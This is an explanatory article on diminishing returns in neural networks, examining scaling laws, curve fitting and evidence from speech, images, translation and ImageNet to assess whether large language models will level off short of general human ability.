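# Diminishing Returns in Neural Networks, and Whether Large Language Models Will Level Off

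## The argument that neural networks level off

Neural networks show diminishing returns when each added unit of data or computing power improves them less than the one before. These networks are the software behind most of today's artificial intelligence, including speech recognition, self-driving cars and large language models such as those in ChatGPT. For more than a decade, developers have improved them largely by adding data and computing power, but some forecasters expect that approach to reach its limits. They think networks improve fast in each new field and then level off short of what the field needs. Their usual example is self-driving cars, and they expect language models to level off in the same way. Others expect language models, or something built on them, to keep improving until they match people across intellectual work, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

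### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the total. The weights are the network's parameters. They start out random, so the output is useless until the network is trained. The training program feeds in examples, such as photographs of road signs, and compares the network's outputs with the right answers. The average error over many examples is the loss. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly that way, and repeats the process with new examples. A network can learn to recognise a stop sign this way without anyone writing a rule for it.

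For a language model the examples are text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers call this first stage of training pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.61 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. Steve Newman's *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) puts the training data of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, and cites a public estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens roughly doubles the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

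Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts practice tasks and the training program adjusts the parameters after each success or failure. Newman estimates that this yields about one bit of learning per attempt, which is tolerable when an attempt takes minutes but very little when it takes a month. After training, the parameters stay fixed while people use the model. Each answer still takes computing power, called inference compute, and a model can often do better on a hard problem by using more of it to write a long chain of reasoning. A developer with more computing power can therefore use it for pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, and returns may fall at a different rate in each.

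To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks let researchers compare models, but Newman points out that the tasks are more clearly defined than real work, and that marking an answer right or wrong ignores much of what matters on a job. Software can produce the correct output and still be needlessly long or duplicate existing code.

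### How to read the charts

Many of the charts in this debate have a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The choice of axis can make the same results look like steady progress or like levelling off. If a hypothetical model family's benchmark score rose by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, its scores would form a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis but a flattening curve on a linear one.

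| Training compute (first model = 1) | Score | Compute added for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – |
| 10 | 50 | 9 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 900 |

These four points form a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis they rise steeply and then almost level off. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about an OpenAI chart that plots a model's performance against the computing power it used. Only the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so linear gains in performance took exponentially more computing power. OpenAI had also left the absolute values off that axis, so nobody could tell how much computing power the gains required. According to the post, a system that beat human experts at science would not set off an explosion of capabilities if it cost $1 billion to do a day's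 worth of tasks.

A chart of scores over time also depends on how quickly developers increase compute. If the developers of the invented model multiply its compute by ten every two years, its score rises by a steady five points a year, although each point takes more compute than the last. If they can manage a tenfold increase only every four years, the score rises half as fast, even though the relation between compute and score hasn't changed.

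The vertical axis can be logarithmic too. One much-cited chart shows the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Newman, that length doubled about every seven months for more than five years, starting at around 3 seconds and reaching around 2 hours in August 2025. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis three quarters of the rise would appear in the last 14 months.

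### Four premises

In full, the argument from other fields to language models runs as follows.

1. In fields such as driving, neural networks improved fast and then levelled off below the level the job needs.
2. The cause was a general property of neural networks.
3. Language models share that property.
4. No new input or method will offset it.

Therefore language models will level off short of general human ability.

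People who reason from self-driving cars to AGI rarely spell out every step. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an early, simpler version of the argument that does not involve neural networks. He reasoned that an AGI with human-level capabilities ought to be able to drive a car, so a self-driving car is "a lower bound on human level intelligence". Chris Urmson, a leading developer of such cars, was then suggesting they could take 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that AGI could hardly be close. His argument depends on self-driving cars arriving before AGI, so it weakens as the cars improve. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had covered 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026.

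*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, by Yarrow Bouchard (2025), makes an argument closer to the four premises. Bouchard sees "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years and puts the probability well below 0.1%. Executives and engineers had promised widespread driverless cars long before, and some of their companies, such as Cruise, no longer exist. Yet driving is routine and repetitive, so it ought to be easy to automate. Bouchard attributes the difficulty to neural networks needing far more examples than a person does and coping badly with situations unlike those examples. In the discussion below the post, Bouchard argues that if such systems cannot manage driving, they have even less prospect of succeeding in science or journalism.

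Bouchard argues that nothing will offset the weakness, because the supply of text is limited and there is no comparably large dataset of models acting on computers. Bouchard adds that reinforcement learning starting without human examples worked for the board game Go but failed for StarCraft, a far more open-ended video game. Bouchard doubts that language models will succeed by a particular date, but expects some other kind of AI to succeed eventually.

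Writers have named at least two properties that driverless cars and language models supposedly share. One is the slow learning that Bouchard describes. Newman compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's vehicles, which had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still working up to harder conditions. Researchers call the ability to learn from few examples sample efficiency. A 2023 article in Communications of the ACM makes the related complaint that a driverless car is safe only to the extent that the road resembles its training data, and says this should remind readers of language models.

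The other answer is unreliability. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also from the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that if people are right 99.999% of the time, a system's commercial value often depends on whether it is too, and hardly at all on whether it is right 50% or 90% of the time. Its main example is cars, but it also mentions a company that wants summaries of financial documents, where errors are costly to correct. The two answers differ because a network might need enormous amounts of data but become very reliable once it has them, in which case the remedy is data. Anyone who argues from self-driving cars to language models has to say which weakness held the cars back, and then show that language models have it too.

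Newman's account of the cars differs from both. In *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) he describes driving, curing cancer and AGI as problems that reveal themselves gradually, so the goal turns out to be further away as work proceeds. By then, Waymo's and Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but were still not ready, 16 years after a promising robot-car contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nobody learns how a car handles windblown rubbish until it can keep to its lane, and it cannot cover enough miles to meet many fire engines until it can handle rubbish. Few people foresaw that pranksters would disable the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, or that one would drive into a construction area and stop in wet concrete.

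On this account, the network may be improving as fast as ever, but people's estimate of the task grows. Newman doubted that enlarging the language models of 2023 would produce AGI, because he knew of no argument that more parameters and data would give them long-term memory. But he has never treated the difficulty as a permanent barrier, and in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* (2025) he writes that AI could become more adaptable than human beings "in a matter of decades".

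The fourth premise is the most important to the argument and the least defended. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini considers the comparison with people who hope to reach the moon by building taller towers. He once found it persuasive, but now replies that physics explains why a tower cannot reach the moon, while no such law is known for language models. A ceiling is still possible, but without such a law, the best reason for being certain of one is missing.

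*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises a different objection by asking how new a method the field would need if language models cannot become AGI. The post lists the steps that led to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long reasoning in 2024. The gaps have shortened since 1967, though a list like this naturally includes more of the recent steps. The list is more useful for showing that "a new method" can mean anything from a fresh start to an addition made within a couple of years.

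### Three conclusions of different strength

"Level off" can mean that returns per unit of compute fall, that progress over time slows, or that progress stops below human level. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

The weakest of these claims is that returns per unit of compute fall. They fall throughout for the invented model family in the table, yet its score still rises by five points a year for as long as its developers can keep multiplying the compute. Researchers summarise real curves of this kind with fitted formulas called scaling laws.

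Growth in spending, cheaper computing, and methods that get more out of the same hardware can all counteract diminishing returns to compute, so progress over time depends on them too. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) changes an earlier forecast that progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025 to "a decent amount faster", in part because AI systems had become more useful for AI research. This is one person's judgement about one year, but it is compatible with diminishing returns to compute.

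Expert impressions of the pace of progress have been unstable. Bouchard's post cites Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022 and said in October 2025 that the cars were nowhere near done. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Karpathy called AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) "slop" that same month and "alien tools" two months later. This reversal was about language models and didn't change his view of cars, so the same expert can think that self-driving is unfinished and that agents are advancing very fast.

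The claim that progress will stop below human level requires the curve to have an asymptote, a level it approaches but does not pass while the method stays the same, and that level must be below what people can do. A curve with falling returns may have an asymptote above or below human level, or none within reach. In the invented example, the score would reach 100 after a millionfold increase over the first model. That increase might be unaffordable, but the limit would then be money. Measuring the fall in returns, however carefully, does not show that progress will stop short of human ability. Researchers also need evidence of where the curve flattens and where people are on the same scale.

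It also matters which ability the scale measures. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* describes the view that language models may keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others essential to transforming the world. It compares language models to chess engines. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beat the one before, yet all of them would score 50% on a test that was half chess and half something else. Someone who holds this view can see models set new records without changing their mind, so they would need to name in advance the tasks that language models will keep failing.

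A person can also take the record of self-driving cars seriously and draw a much weaker conclusion from it. *Self driving car bets* (2023) says that slow progress in cars, and a lifetime of seeing things take surprisingly long, had tempered its author's expectations for AI in general. He still gave at least a 30% chance to "truly crazy stuff" within ten years.

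## What counts as diminishing returns

People use the phrase "diminishing returns" for at least four shapes of curve, which differ in where, if anywhere, improvement ends.

### Four shapes

In the loosest sense, diminishing returns means a falling marginal return, where each additional unit of input brings less improvement than the one before. The invented model family that gained 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute is an example, and only the test's maximum limited its score.

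A power law is a specific form of diminishing returns in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. If doubling the data removes 10% of the loss, the next doubling removes 10% of what remains. With enough input, the loss gets arbitrarily close to zero.

In practice the loss usually has a floor. A model that predicts tosses of a fair coin can't get its average loss below 0.69, the loss from giving each side a probability of one half, however many tosses it trains on. Text is partly unpredictable too, because several words could reasonably come next. Researchers therefore add a constant to the power law to represent the floor.

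An S-curve grows roughly exponentially at first, is steepest at an inflection point, and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. The best-known kind is the logistic curve. Forecasters mostly use S-curves for change over time, such as the spread of an epidemic.

| Shape | Formula | Effect of one more unit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling marginal return (one example) | score = 40 + 10 log₁₀ x | Adds less than the last | None |
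| Power law falling to zero | loss = A·x^(−a) | Removes less than the last | Zero |
| Power law with a floor | loss = E + A·x^(−a) | Removes less than the last | E |
| S-curve (logistic, over time t) | level = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Each year adds more until time m, then less | K |

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, a power law falling to zero is a straight line, while a floor makes the line bend and flatten. Researchers who leave out the floor will mistake the bend for slow improvement. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that this mistake can shrink the estimated exponent to less than half its correct value. They trained small networks on text and on random walks, which are sequences of random hops between linked points. They also considered a more abrupt levelling off, in which each added unit of training data removes a fixed share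 of the remaining loss, so improvement soon nearly stops. Power laws fitted the results better as training data grew, with squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller.

The floor of a fitted scaling curve can be higher than the irreducible loss, which is the lowest loss any model could reach. If researchers enlarge a network but keep its training data the same, its loss levels off at a value that more data would lower. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) studied a case in which the lowest possible error was zero. He had a "teacher" network label a set of images and trained "student" networks to reproduce the labels. The larger students had enough parameters to copy the teacher exactly, but the error levelled off before the students reached the teacher's size. It also levelled off as he added data. The floor therefore came from how he trained the students.

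### What one more unit buys

Most of the debate about language models concerns the power law with a floor:

L(x) = E + A·x^(−a)

Here x is the input, which may be the number of training examples, parameters or arithmetic operations, and L(x) is the loss at that input. E is the floor. The rest, A·x^(−a), is the reducible loss, which more input can still remove. A is its size when x is 1, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as x grows. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), researchers first applied a formula of this kind to neural networks in 1994, to describe how test error changes with the number of training examples.

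The marginal return is the downward slope of this curve:

−dL/dx = a·A·x^(−a−1) = a × (reducible loss) / x

The marginal return shrinks because less reducible loss remains and because one more unit is a smaller share of the total input. A tenfold increase in input cuts the marginal return about 20-fold when the exponent a is 0.3, but only about 11-fold when a is 0.05, even though the second network is improving far more slowly. Because the marginal return falls most steeply for the networks that learn fastest, a steep fall is a poor sign of trouble.

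A better guide is how much the input must grow to halve the reducible loss. If multiplying the input by c halves this loss, then c^(−a) = ½, so c = 2^(1/a). This factor is about 10 when the exponent a is 0.3, and 2^20, or about a million, when a is 0.05. Every halving requires the same factor, so two halvings at an exponent of 0.05 take about a trillion times the input.

### Returns to input and progress over time

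Developers keep increasing their input. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the training compute of the most advanced models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, at least a fourfold increase each year. The table shows how fourfold annual growth would affect the reducible loss.

| Exponent | Input needed to halve the reducible loss | Fall per year with fourfold growth | Years to halve |
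|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 50% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 34% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 13% | 5 |
| 0.05 | About 1,000,000 times | 7% | 10 |

At an exponent of 0.05, quadrupling compute each year multiplies the reducible loss by 4^(−0.05), or 0.933, so the loss falls by about 7% every year. The marginal return per unit of compute falls by more than three quarters every year. The same curve could therefore be described as showing either steady progress or collapsing returns.

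The steady 7% is a share of a shrinking reducible loss, so the tenth year's improvement is only a little over half the size of the first year's. If there is a floor, the total loss falls by a smaller percentage. With a floor of 1.5 and a reducible loss of 0.5, the total falls from 2.00 to 1.97 in the first year, a drop of under 2%. The 7% rate also lasts only while compute keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If developers instead added the same amount of compute every year, the eleventh year's addition would remove only about 0.5% of the remaining reducible loss.

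### Why early data cannot locate the limit

The early part of a curve contains little information about where it ends. Suppose researchers have measured the loss over a hundredfold range of input, and compare two invented formulas:

- High floor: L = 2 + x^(−0.1)
- Low floor: L = 1 + 1.99·x^(−0.044)

| Input | High floor | Low floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 10 (measured) | 2.79 | 2.80 |
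| 100 (measured) | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 2.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 2.08 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.13 | 1.80 |
| No limit on input | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Over the measured range, a curve with a lower floor and a smaller exponent looks almost the same as one with a higher floor and a larger exponent. The two never differ by more than 0.01 there, so slightly noisy measurements could not distinguish them. But the low-floor curve falls below a loss of 2 at about six million units of input, and the high-floor curve never reaches that loss. Reaching a loss of 2.25 takes about a million units on one curve and 39,000 on the other.

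Real scaling laws have the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for all the formulas that fit a set of training runs nearly as well as the best one. In a synthetic example, two such formulas, extrapolated to 300 times the scale of the data, differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. For four published sets of language-model runs, formulas that fit at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed between 14-fold and 146-fold. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further a forecast reaches beyond the pilot runs, and that having to estimate the floor makes it worse.

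Some long-range forecasts have nevertheless been very accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page for one of the openly released Delphi language models, describes a forecast that the developers registered in advance. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of their largest model and used 300 times less compute than training that model. One of the four sets of runs in *Ambiguous Fits* comes from the Delphi series.

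The two findings are compatible, because a small exponent turns a small error in loss into a large error in compute. At an exponent of 0.05, a 5% error in the reducible loss changes the compute estimate by a factor of nearly three. A scaling law can therefore predict the next model's loss well but give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a much lower loss, and an even worse estimate of where the curve levels off.

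Telling an exponential from an S-curve is at least as hard. The logistic curve comes from the equation

growth per year = k·y·(1 − y/K)

where y is the current level, K the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. While y is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is exponential. The table below compares a quantity that doubles every year with two logistic curves that start out the same way.

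| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its early exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. In year five, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 3.1% of that ceiling, so it is 3.1% below the exponential. If measurements are accurate only to about 10%, nobody will notice the slowdown until the quantity reaches about 10% of its ceiling.

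Even perfect early measurements may not show where a curve will level off. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) constructed S-curves whose growth begins to slow only halfway to the ceiling. Such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical at first, so even infinitely many exact data points from that stretch would not distinguish them. The paper also cites a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that put the worldwide total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

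Errors of this kind tend to go in one direction because, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Forecasters who fit an S-curve to a growing quantity are therefore likely to find a slowdown that seems to be starting about now. Fitting an exponential has the opposite problem, because the formula rules out a ceiling.

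Both choices appear in the dispute over the chart of software-task lengths from METR, a research nonprofit. METR fits an exponential to the chart. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the chart's 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so on this fit most of the growth was already over. Ge and colleagues offer the curve as a plausible alternative and accept that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

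Later results went against that curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data up to May 2026, almost a year past the supposed inflection point, and found that growth was still exponential. Growth could still level off at a higher ceiling. They also found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on the unit chosen.

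### When the slope changes

All these calculations assume that the exponent stays the same as the input grows. Sometimes it doesn't. A broken scaling law follows one power law up to a certain scale and another beyond it, so that on two logarithmic axes it looks like straight segments joined by bends, or breaks. With a single break, the formula that Caballero and colleagues propose is

L(x) = E + A·x^(−a)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c·f)

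The break lies at x = d. Well below d, the square bracket is about 1, which leaves the ordinary power law with exponent a. Well above d, the bracket raised to its power is about (x/d)^(−c), so the exponent becomes a + c. The curve therefore steepens at the break if c is positive and flattens if c is negative. With a = 0.05 and c = 0.25, the exponent rises to 0.3, and the next halving takes ten times the input instead of a million times. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and each further break adds another bracket.

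With enough breaks, this formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that it is right. Caballero and colleagues tested it by fitting it to smaller training runs and checking its predictions for larger ones. Of the five formulas compared, it gave the best predictions on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) also argues that scaling laws must extrapolate accurately as well as fit the points already measured.

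Their arithmetic experiment shows that a break can be hard to predict from the data before it. They trained a small network to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples, and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. At around 415 examples, the error began to fall much faster. They could predict the rest of the curve only if their data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to 415 examples, almost exactly at the break. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

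Some formulas let the loss curve bend in only one direction. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits language-model loss with a floor plus two ordinary power laws. When both power-law terms are positive, the one with the larger exponent shrinks faster and leaves mainly the slower one, so the curve can bend only towards slower improvement, and forecasts made with this formula cannot show a sudden acceleration.

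Breaks are a problem for both sides of the argument about language models. Forecasters who extend a long straight line and those who expect a flattened curve to stay flat both assume that no break lies ahead.

### Three hard cases

A chart of performance against compute is better for identifying diminishing returns than a chart of performance over time. Suppose developers stop enlarging their models for two years because investors have lost interest. Performance hardly changes, so the chart over time shows a plateau, but improvement resumes when investment does. The chart against compute would show no plateau, because the developers stayed at one point on the curve during the pause. Nobody learned anything new about the curve's slope in that time.

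The case is less clear if the investors left because progress had become too expensive. Ge and colleagues suggest that the basic abilities of language models levelled off because of the prohibitive cost of scaling. In that case, diminishing returns did cause the plateau, by making further progress too expensive to fund, and cheaper compute could end it.

Progress may also stall until someone finds a better way to train. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one such discovery. An influential rule from 2020 had developers increase parameters much faster than data, which left early language models under-trained. In 2022, other researchers found that the two should grow at the same rate. If a curve flattens under the old rule, the flattening may be real but not apply to later methods. Small improvements in method can also have the same effect as a large increase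 in compute. At an exponent of 0.05, lowering A by 10% is equivalent to using about eight times the compute.

Careless experiments can produce a false stall in the same way. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and found no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate one.

A series of such discoveries can produce smooth growth. Ge and colleagues treat the ability of language models as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for training in long reasoning. They prove that if many evenly spaced S-curves are multiplied together, growth continues until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. Overall ability therefore keeps growing as long as new methods arrive, even though each method on its own shows diminishing returns. Fitting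 a curve cannot determine whether research will keep producing new methods.

Finally, a small reduction in loss may be very useful. A system that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without an error, if its errors are independent and it can't correct them. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing about 138, so an improvement of half a percentage point doubles the length of the tasks it can do. Sinha and others, cited by Ge and colleagues, show that shrinking gains in the accuracy of single steps can compound into exponential growth in task length. Returns can therefore diminish in loss while increasing in usefulness. But a lower loss sometimes brings no improvement on a task that people care about.

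## Measured curves in speech, images, translation, games and weather

Returns to data and computing power have diminished in every field where researchers have measured them carefully. The rate varies widely between fields and has been a poor predictor of which ones ended up with useful systems. Several fields have also seemed to level off for reasons that had little to do with neural networks.

### Varying only the data

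The first large comparison came from the Chinese search company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each field, they chose leading network designs and drew subsets from a large, shuffled training set. Each subset was about twice the size of the last, and the largest was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. They searched for the best network size for each subset, then tested the best networks on the same held-out examples. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics processor time.

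The search for the best size was necessary because a network of fixed size levels off as training data is added. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger networks went on improving. Anyone who had tested only the smallest network might have attributed the plateau to the speech task rather than the network's size.

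With the best network at each step, error followed a power law in all four fields.

| Task | Measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, five guesses allowed | Error rate | 0.49 | 4 times |
| Images | Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 7 times |
| Images, one guess allowed | Error rate | 0.31 | 9 times |
| Speech | Wrong characters | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.13 | 220 times |
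| Language modelling, by character | Cross-entropy | 0.09 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, by word | Cross-entropy | 0.07 | 20,000 to 36,000 times |

Better designs lowered the whole curve but hardly changed its slope. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a better training algorithm for the character models cut their loss by about 5% at every data size. Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so real networks improved more slowly with added data than expected, and language models improved much more slowly.

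Hestness and colleagues divide a full learning curve into three regions. In the first, the network has very little data and its predictions are no better than guesses. Image classifiers that had seen fewer than about 25 photographs per category were almost always wrong. The second is the power-law region, where the exponents in the table apply. In the third, the curve flattens towards a floor, which mistakes in the labels can raise. The researchers saw this floor only in toy problems, not in any of the four applications. Some of the largest language models did worse than the trend predicted, but retuning their training settings usually closed much of the gap.

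Error rate and cross-entropy measure different things, so the exponents do not rank the fields by difficulty. Error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, which cannot exceed 100%. Cross-entropy, the −ln *p* loss used for language models, has no upper limit. Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a classifier raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 for one photograph. Its error rate stays the same, because its top guess was already right, but its loss on the photograph falls from 0.51 to 0.11. The same image networks could therefore have an exponent of 0.31, 0.35 or 0.49, depending on the measure.

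Hestness and colleagues also fitted their language curves without a floor, which can make an exponent look much too small. Language models probably do learn more slowly than image classifiers, but by less than the exponents of 0.07 and 0.3 suggest.

Even so, judging by these results in 2017, language looked like the field most likely to stall first. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to become much more accurate. Developers then supplied the data, and language models became the most versatile of the four kinds of system.

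### The same curve in other kinds of data

Three years later, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the comparison to fields with less in common. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), they trained transformers to predict images, video, pictures with captions, and the answers to mathematics problems. In each case, as compute grew, the loss fell toward a floor, following a power law. They took the figures for text from earlier language models.

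| Data | Exponent for compute | Floor (loss per token) | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | 38 times |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | 140 times |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.17 | 0.14 | 59 times |
| Text | 0.048 | None found | 1.9 million times |

A network needs far more compute to get close to its floor when it has to predict more detail. Networks with about a billion parameters modelled photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels almost perfectly. Getting equally close for the same photographs at 32 × 32 pixels would take about 10²³ times as much compute, if the fitted curves hold that far.

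Henighan and colleagues took the 32 × 32 image networks and trained them further to name the object in each picture. Classification error kept falling steadily with network size, even among networks so large that their loss on the original task was flattening out near its floor. The last small reductions in that loss apparently came from learning much of what the networks needed to recognise objects. A flattening loss curve for a language model is therefore weak evidence that its abilities are levelling off.

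The mathematics result is less encouraging. The problems have definite answers, with no randomness in the outcome, yet the fitted curve has a floor above zero on problems harder than those in training. Larger networks did better on the hard problems only to the extent that they did better on familiar ones, so size did not separately improve their ability to extrapolate. Bouchard sees the same weakness in self-driving cars. However, these were small networks trained only on mathematics exercises, so the result is weak evidence about a model also trained on textbooks and long reasoning.

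Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained 21 transformers of different sizes on between 134 and 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded for Amazon's Alexa, and fitted one formula to all the results. The irreducible loss, or floor, was about 0.31. LSTMs, an older network design, levelled off at the same value. This suggests that the floor comes from the recordings, so treating it as the limit of the whole field can be misleading. Halving the loss above the floor took 34 times the compute for transformers and 64 times for LSTMs.

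But these networks were predicting about the next tenth of a second of sound. Nobody can predict exactly how a speaker will sound next, though a listener can usually tell which words were just spoken. Droppo and Elibol left open whether a lower loss would reduce transcription errors. The returns to data also differed. These networks needed 14 times the data to cut the predictable part of their loss by 5%. In Baidu's transcription experiments, the same increase would have removed more than half the errors. Speech has no single rate of diminishing returns, and the same is presumably true of driving, where Waymo's researchers have since measured power laws too.

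### A forecast for 2025

The best-known warning about diminishing returns is *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), from a group led by Neil Thompson at MIT. The group gathered 1,058 papers and compared the accuracy of published networks with the computing power they used. Their main example was ImageNet, a test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

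They plotted error against compute on two logarithmic axes and found a slope of −0.11:

error ∝ compute^(−0.11), so compute ∝ (1/error)^(1/0.11) ≈ (1/error)^9

Halving the error therefore takes 2^9, or about 500, times the compute. The confidence interval for the power ran from 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to between 128 and about 15,000 times the compute. The theoretical minimum was much lower. A statistical model needs at least *k*² times the data to become *k* times more accurate. If the network has to grow in step with the data, compute rises by *k*⁴, or 16 times for each halving of the error.

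Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, projected that ImageNet error would fall to 5% by 2025 if recent progress continued. They estimated that training such a system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They expected that no one would pay this and that researchers would either find more efficient methods or make much slower progress.

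The $100 billion figure doesn't follow from the ninth-power curve. The best error in the 2020 paper was 11.5%, and cutting it to 5% on that curve takes about 1,800 times the compute. The paper's projection uses 100,000 times, which is close to what its other estimate implies, a nearly fourteenth-power curve based on the hardware each team reported using. The paper starts from a cost of about $1 million, so the ninth-power curve would have given around $2 billion. An exponential formula that fitted the past data about as well gave $10¹⁹.

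ImageNet error never reached 5%. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, reduced it to 9.0% with a Google system, and a year later *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) improved on the previous best by 0.1 points. In April 2026 the leaderboard site Codesota (2026) still ranked CoCa first. A chart of the record over time would show a clear plateau, as the warning implied.

Nobody tried to get the improvement by spending much more on compute, so the results don't show that compute had become too expensive. CoCa's main training run took five days on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Noisy Student, the leading system when Thompson and colleagues wrote, had used about 1,000 chips of an earlier generation for six days. Researchers had little reason to push further on this test. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 12% of its original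 labels are wrong, which is more than the 5% error rate set as the target. Wrong labels are only part of the explanation, because the best model tested in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) still scored only about 90% on corrected labels for 625 of the categories.

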